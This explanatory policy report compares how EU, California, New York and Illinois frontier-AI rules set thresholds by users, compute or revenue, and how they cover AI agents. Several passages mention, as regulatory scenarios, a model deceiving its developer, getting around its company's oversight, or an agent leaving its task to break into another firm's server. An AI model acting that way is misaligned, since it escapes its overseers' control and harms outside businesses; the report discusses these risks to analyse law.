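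The study does not set a value for the reporting threshold or the trigger. The authors expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which they think would require hundreds of providers to report. They suggest adjusting it over time to cover, for example, 90 percent of users or the 100 largest providers. For the trigger, they suggest treating reach as relevant only when it is in the millions of users. Because nobody has the data to set these values well, they propose starting reporting several months before the regulator decides on them. A provider that had started reporting would continue until it could show that it was below the threshold.

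| Threshold | What it counts | Value | Period | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study's reporting threshold | Users of any general-purpose model offered by one provider | Thousands | Probably a month | The provider reports its user numbers monthly |
| Study's trigger | Users of one model, added up across providers | Millions | A month | The regulator can treat reach as a factor in the model's systemic risk |
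| AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users with access to one model | 10,000 | None stated | The Commission presumes a high impact on the market |

The study's trigger and the Act's threshold can give different results. Suppose that in the worked example all 3,000 API accounts belong to European businesses and the app users are private individuals. If the businesses behind the 50 products' users do not count, the model has 3,000 registered business users, well short of the Act's 10,000, while more than 2 million people use it. Conversely, a model sold to 12,000 small firms with two users each would pass the Act's threshold with 24,000 users, a tiny fraction of what the study's trigger would require.

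Röttger and colleagues quote the Act's figure of 10,000 business users but do not explain how their trigger relates to it. A trigger in the millions fits better with the Annex's separate criterion of registered end users, for which the Act gives no value. The presumption based on 10,000 is in the Annex, so the Commission could not replace that figure with their trigger unless the Annex were amended. The monthly files would not show whether a model had passed 10,000 business users, because none of the three columns separates businesses from private individuals.

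Platform law has since given some support to the experts' claim that companies can count their European users. On 31 August 2026, the Commission announced that it would treat ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act because it had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). OpenAI reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly recipients of ChatGPT search in the EU over the six months to 31 March, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). That figure is for a service, but the AI Act would need a count for each model behind it. Even so, a model that answered only 5 percent of those people would have about 8 million users, enough to pass a threshold of a few million.

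It is less clear whether the Commission intends to use the proposal. The expert pool's work contributed to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, but in its FAQ on the guidelines, the Commission explains designation without giving a number of users or a way to count them.

### User numbers in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is the EU's main guide to what providers should do once their models are in the stricter category. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. Companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

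Röttger and colleagues had only the third draft to work from, and found that reach played a small part in it. The draft's four main types of risk all came from frontier capabilities. It treated risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination as secondary, and listed the number of users as a possible source of risk. Röttger and colleagues still concluded that the draft's obligations would suit a model designated partly for its reach. For example, a provider could include tests for bias in the same report that covers dangerous capabilities, although protecting the model's parameters from theft would do little about bias.

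The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also has no user threshold. The Code lists the number of business users and end users among the potential sources of systemic risk. It includes people who use a system built on the model, whom a count of API accounts alone would miss. A company may time a lighter round of testing to a change in user access, and it must update its report to the AI Office if a material change in how people use the model undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Growth from 500 to 50,000 business customers might be such a change, but no particular number requires an update.

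The Code's drafters could not have set a threshold for classifying models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers published while the Code was still in draft, lists those thresholds among the issues that the Code should not address.

The final Code makes the study's conclusion look somewhat optimistic. It divides the characteristics of systemic risks into essential and contributing ones. Growing with a model's reach is a contributing characteristic, but being specific to high-impact capabilities is essential, as it is in the Act. A provider designated for its reach could therefore argue that ordinary bias falls outside the Code too. It would have to consider risks to non-discrimination and democratic processes when drawing up its initial list of risks, but it could then drop them. The Code requires every signatory to assess harmful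 manipulation, but it describes this as strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior, which would not obviously cover a model that is slanted by accident.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter intended it to be narrow. In their statement accompanying the final text, they write that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, because the core of systemic risk is the most advanced capabilities. They urge the European Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. The Commission's page on the final Code also describes the chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Yet according to the earlier questions and answers, some less advanced models may also pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out longer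 tasks). If the Commission designated such a model for its reach, little in the Code would have been written for its provider's situation.

### The people an agent acts on

The European Commission calls its thinking on how to regulate agents preliminary. The study is of little help on this question because the definition of reach leaves out most of the people an agent acts on.

An insurer in Lyon might use an agent to process car insurance claims, with 30 employees giving it instructions. Over a month, the agent emails 60,000 claimants and requests repair records from the computer systems of 2,000 garages. If the insurer connects through an API, it counts as one user. If it reports the 30 employees who use its internal interface, the count is 31, including the API account. The 62,000 claimants and garages are not counted unless they use the model for another reason, though they would be harmed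 if the agent rejected valid claims or damaged the garages' records.

Some of these outsiders arguably fit the definition. A claimant who replies to the agent's email gives the model an input and the model responds, which is direct interaction by the study's wording. But none of the three metrics would count the claimant, who has no account with the insurer's AI system and does not visit an interface. A garage whose server only receives a request is outside both the definition and the metrics, like someone whose email passes through a spam filter.

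The Code of Practice deals with this situation better than the study does, though only for signatories whose models are already in the stricter category. The sources of risk it lists include access to tools, the ability to run many copies in parallel, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. The tendencies it says providers should consider include acting without reasonable regard for the legally protected interests of the people affected. Signatories must identify the victim or affected group when they report a serious incident, and they normally have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. The garages would appear in such a report only if the harm was serious enough, and only after it had happened.

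Röttger and colleagues would reply that counting indirect exposure makes reach "effectively infinite". This objection is serious because an agent that browses the web contacts thousands of sites, mostly in ways as harmless as a visit by a person, and a count that included them all would be a poor measure of risk. The objection is strongest for exposure that nobody can trace, such as reading an AI-written article that others have copied and shared. An agent's actions usually leave records, so the insurer could count from its logs how many claimants the agent emailed and how many garages' systems it used. These numbers are large but finite. However, the logs belong to the insurer, so the model's developer may never see them, and someone would still have to decide which actions are serious enough to count.

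## 2024 to 2025: California settles on a revenue test

The experts advising the European Commission rejected a revenue test because even a small company may serve many users. They finished in June 2025, and within weeks a California committee was adding a revenue test to a bill on frontier AI. The committee had a different purpose, to keep startups out of the law. California's first attempt at such a law had counted neither users nor revenue.

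SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to a California Assembly analysis, this was the cost of the computing power, so salaries and data did not count. The bill priced that power at average market rates for cloud computing, so coverage depended partly on the rental price of chips. Training with 10^26 operations would take about 89 million hours on the Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed. That would cost $178 million at $2 an hour, which is above the bill's threshold, but $89 million at $1 an hour, which would have exempted the same model.

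A developer could estimate the cost of training before it began. But that cost does not depend on how many people later use the model, so it did not measure exposure.

The bill would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of training compute costs for a first offense and 30 percent for a repeat, or about $18 million and $53 million for the model whose training compute was priced at $178 million.

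Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill written for a hearing on 16 July, reproduces much of his message. He objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was deployed in high-risk environments, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This second complaint is partly about exposure. Despite both complaints, the law he signed a year later still starts from 10^26 operations and takes no account of where people use the model. The main difference is that its duties are much lighter.

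### The expert report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on how the state should govern advanced AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, set out the group's conclusions without endorsing any bill. They distinguish four kinds of threshold and give an example of each from another field:

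| Kind of threshold | Possible test for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees need not keep certain logs of work injuries |
| Cost | Compute used in training | Plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on their type, need a permit |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
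| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for platforms with 45 million users |

Revenue is a developer threshold, and the AI Act's count of business users is an impact threshold. In the table, only the lead limit measures something close to the hazard.

They mainly advise picking the kind of threshold that matches the purpose. A legislature that wants to encourage startups can exempt small businesses by head count or revenue. One that wants to discourage misuse of dangerous capabilities should look at test results, and one worried about large-scale disruption from widespread use should look at impact. They add that impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount, and mention systems that affect people's jobs, housing or health care.

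They then give three practical criteria. Determination time is when the quantity becomes known. This matters because a developer cannot follow rules about training data if it learns only after release that the rules apply. Measurability is how hard the quantity is to measure and whether people agree on a method. External verifiability is whether anyone other than the developer can check the result. As a warning, they cite an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and few complied.

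The next table applies these criteria to the quantities in the three laws. The report itself assesses only compute in this detail.

| Quantity | When the developer knows it | How well defined it is | Who else can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly good methods exist, but training on another model's output complicates the accounting | Companies that run the data centers |
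| Annual revenue | After the year ends | Accounting rules exist, but the law has to say whose revenue counts | Auditors, and the public if the company publishes accounts |
| Business users of a model | After release | No agreed method | Companies that hold the customer records |

Revenue does well on all three. Even so, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that generic developer-level thresholds are "generally undesirable" for AI. Their example is DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models had worldwide influence in early 2025. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by conventional measures such as head count. A company-wide test can also wrongly cover a huge firm that works in another industry and is only experimenting with AI.

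DeepSeek is a better example against head counts than against SB 53. By outside estimates, training its early 2025 models took a few times 10^24 operations, far below SB 53's compute threshold, so the law would not have covered them regardless of the company's revenue.

The report also advises against using training compute alone and, like Heim and Koessler, suggests that compute works best as a first filter. It calls tests of risk and of downstream impact promising, but warns that developers may not know how others use their models, especially open ones.

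### From compute alone to $500 million

When SB 53 reached the Assembly committee in July 2025, it covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. From 2027 the state's attorney general could have used regulations to redefine who was covered, but only to include well-resourced developers at the frontier.

At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to add a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million. The analysis gives the reason as "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". It takes the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had published nine days before the hearing. Anthropic's proposal also suggested an alternative test of about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, but the amendment used only revenue.

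The committee presented this change as a response to the expert report, which had called compute an imperfect measure when used alone. This is only partly convincing. The experts worried that compute is a poor proxy for risk, and a revenue condition doesn't fix that because it can only remove developers from coverage. The same part of the report warns against developer-level tests, though it allows a revenue test when the aim is to protect startups, which was the committee's stated aim.

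By 11 September the figure was $500 million. The analysis for that day's hearing by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, again titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the other concessions to opponents, which were to drop independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replace the attorney general's power to redefine the covered group with a yearly review that only makes recommendations. The analysis does not explain why $500 million was better than $100 million.

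The September version also created a lighter tier of duties for developers that exceed the compute threshold but not the revenue one. Compared with the July version, it removed most duties from a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue and added some for one with $50 million. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists mostly trade groups as opponents, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. The largest AI companies gained nothing directly from the higher revenue threshold, since their revenue was already well above $500 million.

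In all these documents, the purpose of the revenue test is to relieve smaller firms. Neither committee analysis describes it as a measure of how many people a model reaches or how much harm it could do. The Act is consistent with this, since its yearly review is meant to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers". But the test also determines who must manage the risks of agents, so it matters which developers it leaves out.

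### What the Act counts and whom it binds

The $500 million test adds the gross revenue of a frontier developer's affiliates to its own. In AGORA's copy of the Act, an affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The total therefore includes the revenue of a parent company and the parent's other subsidiaries. A minority investor's revenue would not normally count, because the investor does not control the developer.

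The Act does not define gross revenue. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a model through a cloud company, which keeps a quarter and passes on $450 million. The developer exceeds the threshold if gross revenue means what customers paid, but not if it means what the developer received. Under accounting rules, the answer usually depends on who controls the service before the customer gets it, so two developers with the same customers and income could fall into different tiers because their contracts differ.

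Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
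| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Internal use | No specific duty | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No further duty |
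| Public statements | Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Make no materially false statement about following the framework |
| Employees who work on safety | Do not retaliate when they report dangers, and tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel for reports |
| Civil penalties under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the summaries on internal use. A large frontier developer's framework must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

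The duty to report incidents depends on compute alone, so it also applies to a developer with no revenue. However, the Act defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit deception. An agent that damaged a few hundred businesses' records without injuring anyone would normally fall outside the definition.

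The last row of the table is important because a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the Act sets no civil penalty for it. The developer's employees can sue if it retaliates against them. Any other enforcement would have to come under a different California law.

### The wait for January

Because the Act uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a fast-growing company enters the heavier tier late. If a frontier developer's sales grow at a steady rate of tenfold a year, and its monthly sales reach an annual rate of $500 million at the end of March, its sales since January add up to $500 million in mid-September and about $1.1 billion by the end of December. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January, nine months after reaching the $500 million rate, when its annual rate is about $2.8 billion.

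The wait is longer if the same kind of company takes in $499 million in its first calendar year. It reaches the $500 million annual rate in early August but stays in the lighter tier through the end of the following year. When it moves up, 17 months after reaching that rate, its sales are running at nearly $13 billion a year. If agent runs grow in proportion to sales, the company has about 25 times as many per day as it did in August.

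Anthropic came close to this pattern. The company reported annualized revenue of about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion by that August. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the rate grew from about $100 million to about $1 billion during 2024. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, Anthropic's revenue for calendar 2024 can be estimated at about $390 million. The estimate would be higher if most of the growth came early in the year.

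The Act took effect only in January 2026. Had it applied a year earlier, Anthropic would probably have spent 2025 in the lighter tier (assuming it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations). It released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, that year. The $100 million threshold of July 2025 would have put it in the heavier tier all year. In practice, Anthropic already published its own safety policy. It is certainly in the heavier tier in 2026, because it took in at least $650 million in the first eight months of 2025, even if its revenue never rose above the January rate.

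Conversely, a developer whose revenue drops to $400 million leaves the heavier tier the following January, even if customers are still running agents on its models.

The Act could shorten the wait by using the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Under that rule, the company in the first example would have crossed the threshold when its figures for April to June came in. But a seasonal business could move in and out of the tier, and developers would have less time to prepare. Using the preceding calendar year's revenue at least gives every company a fixed number from which it can work out its duties for the next twelve months.

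### A rocket company's revenue, and a laboratory with none

The affiliate rule can remove the wait. xAI, which develops the Grok models, bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Elon Musk has controlled all three. X alone takes in well over $500 million a year, and SpaceX takes in many times that, so xAI is over the revenue line even if nobody pays for Grok. The SpaceX deal probably didn't change xAI's status under the Act, because companies with the same controller are affiliates whether or not they merge.

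This works well as a test of resources, because a company inside such a group can pay for safety staff, but it is a poor test of exposure. An independent laboratory with $400 million in sales, all from a popular agent, would be in the lighter tier, while a laboratory inside the rocket group would be in the heavier one even if it had no customers. If the group sold its AI laboratory to an owner with no other business, the laboratory could leave the heavier tier even though its model, users and agents had not changed.

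If a large company buys a startup in June, the startup seems to enter the heavier tier immediately, because it now has an affiliate whose revenue in the previous year was above the threshold. However, the wording could arguably be read to count only firms that were already affiliates in that year.

A laboratory with no product and no high-revenue affiliate is the hardest case for the revenue test. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It has raised billions of dollars from investors, but money from selling shares is not revenue. If such a company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and ran thousands of agents on it for its own research, it would be a frontier developer but not a large frontier developer.

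Because the company uses its models only internally, it would not have to publish anything about the model either. The Act requires a transparency report only on deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party. The company would not need a safety framework or have to send summaries of the risks from internal use, even though it uses its models in no other way. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid retaliating against employees.

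(Interest might bring in a very rich laboratory. At 4 percent, $12.5 billion in the bank earns $500 million a year. Whether interest counts as gross revenue is another thing the Act does not settle.)

### Regulating companies or models

Some critics of revenue tests still think the law should regulate companies rather than individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) make this case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue, roughly, that the most serious risks depend on what a developer does as a whole, including how it protects its secrets, how it uses models internally and how well it monitors them. Rules for individual models fit this poorly because a company may revise its models every few weeks and use one to train the next. They favor a trigger based on a company's spending on AI research and development.

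SB 53 already partly regulates companies rather than models. A developer comes under the law because of its model, but the framework, the rules on internal use and the protection of employees all concern the company. The remaining disagreement is over which number should determine the companies covered. A threshold based on AI research spending would cover a laboratory that has no product but spends $2 billion on research, and would probably exclude a retailer trying out AI. The experts' objection to generic company-level tests would also be weaker, because this spending is specific to AI. Spending is harder to measure than revenue, though, because a company has some freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research but must record all its sales.

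Those who prefer to regulate models can object that the hazard comes from the model, so the revenue exemption contradicts the legislature's own reason for acting. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from before the final votes in 2025, makes this objection: "A 10^26‑FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." The author expects SB 53 to reduce risk very little and thinks its costs outweigh its benefits for companies of all sizes. The post attributes the exemption to coalition-building and advises companies that rely on it to expect it to narrow.

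*More on SB 53* also criticizes the use of company-wide revenue. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and manufacturers, and the Act gives each of them a reason to license a model instead of building one. The author concedes that nearly all of them would license one anyway because frontier training is expensive, so this drawback looks small for now.

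The licensing point matters more for agents. On the author's reading, a large company that adapts someone else's model has no duties under the Act, because a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10^26 operations. A commenter on the post disputes this because the Act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. The author's reading seems better, since the definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used", but the text could be clearer. If it is right, a bank with $20 billion in revenue could run 50,000 agents on a licensed model, and only the model's developer would have duties under the Act.

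Another criticism is that a fixed threshold discourages growth. The post points to France, where firms face extra obligations once they have fifty employees, and argues that thresholds can reduce the number of challengers to the largest companies. This effect is probably weak for SB 53. If the heavier duties cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 1 percent of revenue at $500 million, and a fast-growing company would have little reason to turn away customers to avoid them. Crossing the threshold also adds fewer new duties because developers in the lighter tier already report incidents and publish basic facts about their models. The French threshold affects much smaller firms, for which a fixed cost is a much larger share of revenue.

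The best defense of the revenue test is that compliance can take a large share of a small developer's revenue. A $5 million compliance program would cost a developer with $20 million in sales a quarter of its revenue. *More on SB 53* accepts that there is a practical case for exempting smaller developers, because expensive compliance could otherwise protect established companies from new competitors. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that regulation should not require more than organizations have the resources to do.

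Revenue is a rougher guide to resources in this industry than in most, because frontier developers often pay for training with investors' money, and a company with no sales may have billions to spend. The compute test also screens out most small firms by itself. Wiener described the developers above 10^26 operations as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A supporters' letter in the Senate analysis, apparently about an earlier version of the bill, claimed on the basis of compute alone that the bill would put "no burden on smaller companies". If that was right, the revenue test spared few companies in 2025. It will spare more as chips become cheaper and smaller firms can afford 10^26 operations, and by then their models may be as capable as the ones that worried the legislature.

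Revenue is also easier to check than a count of users, because auditors and tax authorities already use a company's accounts. But the Act does not require a company to declare that it has passed $500 million, so a private company decides its own status, much as in the New York example that the expert report gives as a warning. The attorney general can examine its accounts later in a lawsuit. New York, which had started with the cost of training, later adopted the same $500 million figure, so a developer can work out its status in both states from one set of accounts.

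## 2025 to 2026: New York, Illinois, South Korea and China set their own tests

New York began with a different test. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 picked out developers by how much they had spent on training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it. The rewrite reached the legislature on 6 January 2026, and she signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. (The December text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so on paper the spending test seems to have been in force for about a week in March.)

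### How the spending test worked

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Hochul signed it in December, defined a frontier model in two ways. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered knowledge distillation, which means using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model counted if it came from a frontier model of the first kind and its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The Senate's first version of the bill had no such minimum, so a distilled model could have counted however little its compute cost.

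The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Training one model of the first kind was enough to meet the spending condition, because its compute alone cost more than $100 million. A company that only distilled other developers' models, at $8 million each, would have had to make thirteen before the duties applied to it.

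Compute cost meant the cost of the final training run, at average published US cloud computing prices when training began. Experiments and failed runs did not count, so a laboratory that spent $300 million on experiments and $90 million on the final run would have been below the threshold. The company calculated the cost itself, and the law required only a reasonable assessment.

The total had no time limit, so a developer that had once passed $100 million would have stayed covered even if its sales collapsed. If it sold all the rights to a model, the buyer became the large developer and took over the duties. The 2026 amendment dropped that rule and defined a frontier developer as whoever trained the model. A buyer that has never trained a large model does not seem to fit this definition, even if it runs as many agents on the model as the seller did.

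### Who asked for revenue, and why

Governor Hochul requested the changes to New York's RAISE Act. A New York governor can sign a bill on the promise that the legislature will pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, in the next session. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's law. She and Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, settled on a version that uses much of California's text but keeps some of New York's provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

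Hochul gave two reasons for wanting changes. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", a complaint about the duties that would apply equally to a bill with a revenue test. She gave the more relevant reason in her press release, in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, which was that she wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

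In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), the industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the act's alignment with California as a step toward less "patchwork policy". Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, wrote that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied her. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, thought business concerns had outweighed any wish she had to restrain AI.

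No one claims in these statements that revenue is a better guide than spending to how dangerous a model is or how widely people use it. New York wanted to match California's number, which California had not explained either.

Besides changing the threshold, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90% and removed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The December text defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment also removed a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protections, but the December text contains neither. According to MultiState, earlier revisions had already removed them.

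For agents, the biggest loss may be the broader definition of a reportable incident. The December text counted a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as an incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that left its task and broke into another company's server could have met that definition without hurting anyone. The amended law uses California's definition, under which a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

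### Three companies under both tests

The first of three hypothetical companies is a laboratory that has spent $400 million on the final training runs of two frontier models and has $30 million in annual revenue. The second is a manufacturer with $20 billion in revenue that has trained one model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $150 million. The third is a software firm with $40 million in revenue that has spent $8 million distilling another developer's frontier model and sells an agent built on the distilled model to 30,000 small businesses.

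| Company | Spending test, December 2025 | Revenue test, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with high spending and little revenue | Large developer, with all the duties | Frontier developer, with only the lighter duties |
| Manufacturer with one frontier model | Large developer, with all the duties | Large frontier developer, with all the duties |
| Small firm that distils a larger model | Has made a frontier model, but is not a large developer and has no duties | Has not made a frontier model and has no duties |

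The spending test had the advantage that it could have covered a developer, such as the laboratory, before it had any customers. The December text also defined deployment to include using a frontier model, except for purposes such as training, developing or evaluating models. The laboratory would therefore have needed a written safety protocol before running agents on its own accounts and purchasing. The amended law follows California on internal use, so the laboratory would have no such duty.

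Both tests cover the manufacturer, but the spending test might not have done so for long. Like SB 1047, it valued computing at market prices, so as chips became cheaper, more models above 10^26 operations would have fallen below its threshold. The revenue test covers the manufacturer whatever computing costs. But most of the manufacturer's revenue comes from machines, and would be the same whether its model ran one agent or a million.

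The small firm probably has the greatest exposure of the three, because its agent works on the books, orders or payments of 30,000 businesses, but neither test covers it. The distillation rule would mostly have covered companies that were already large developers, although it looked as though it was written for a firm like this one. If the laboratory had distilled one of its own frontier models for $8 million, the small model would also have been a frontier model, and the laboratory would have needed a safety protocol before releasing it.

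The amendment undid that useful result. As MultiState notes, the final definition leaves out distilled models, so a small model counts only if the developer used more than 10^26 operations on it. Developers often use smaller models for high-volume work because they cost less to run. A company above the revenue threshold could therefore publish a framework for its largest model and run most of its customers' agents on a smaller one that the law doesn't cover.

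Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the switch to revenue narrows the group of developers with the heavier duties. The switch does remove laboratories that spend heavily and sell little, but it also widens the group slightly, because a company with high revenue can now qualify with a frontier model that cost less than $100 million. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* concludes that either test captures the country's largest AI developers and probably leaves startups out. This seems right for most companies today, since the tests differ mainly for well-funded laboratories without products, and it explains why the change caused little public argument.

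Training spending doesn't measure exposure, because a model costs the same to train whether or not anyone uses it. Revenue rises with use if the company sells access to its model, but a price cut can double the number of agent runs without changing revenue.

### Registration and penalties in New York

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of oversight. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of state law containing this rule, requires the statement to list the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially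 or the model changes owner.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme. It opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Large developers must submit summaries of the risks from internal use within 30 days after the end of each quarter, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

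DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so competitors and journalists can see who is missing. This partly fixes a weakness in California's law, which lets private companies decide their own status. A company close to the threshold may have trouble with the first deadline, because its status on 1 January 2027 depends on its revenue for all of 2026, and its accounts will not be closed by then.

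The fee could also depend on how DIGIT reads the law. Registered companies pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law, but the law does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each. If DIGIT set the shares in proportion to revenue instead, a company with large sales from other businesses would pay more and a specialist AI laboratory would pay less.

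The required contents of the statement do not include how many customers a company has or how many agents those customers run. But the statement must also contain any other information DIGIT requires, and the New York State Senate's text of the amendment lets DIGIT consider additional reporting or publication requirements. DIGIT could therefore collect figures on exposure from registered companies without a new law, though it would get none from companies below the revenue threshold. It must also publish a yearly report from 2028, in which it can recommend changes to the Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Hochul was already looking for ways to build on the law in the fall of 2026.

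The penalties come in two parts:

- The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The violations are failing to publish or send a required document, making false statements, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. The clause names only large frontier developers.
- DIGIT can charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file a disclosure statement or correct a false one, plus any fees it owes.

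A frontier developer below $500 million that hides an incident therefore faces no penalty under the first part, as in California. A full year of the daily charge comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the threshold. The clause imposing the charge also has a drafting error, because it applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", which the Act never defines. The term presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

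Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that developers would be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems enable. The amended Act instead penalizes developers for failing to meet disclosure and reporting requirements or to follow their own frameworks, and victims cannot sue under it.

The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it sets no minimum number of users in the state. One customer in Buffalo would apparently be enough. The Act is less clear about an agent that runs on a server in Texas for a Texan customer and logs in to the computers of a hospital in Albany. The model arguably operates partly in New York, in which case the law could cover harm to people who don't use the model. On a narrower reading, only the locations of the server and the customer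 would matter.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold in SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but also requires developers above the threshold to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. California had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53.

An audit requirement makes it more important to set the threshold in the right place. A company with revenue just under $500 million avoids writing a safety framework and a few summaries in California, and in Illinois it also avoids an outside audit of its safety work. The laboratory with $400 million of training costs and $30 million in revenue would not be audited, while the manufacturer would be audited every year for a model that may be used mainly to answer its engineers' questions.

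An audit can also partly make up for a crude threshold, because an auditor inside a company may see how it uses its models. The auditor could tell from logs whether a developer runs ten agents or ten million, which can't be determined from its revenue. Whether auditors look at such logs will depend on the scope of the audit. An audit limited to a company's own framework would cover agent use only as far as the framework does.

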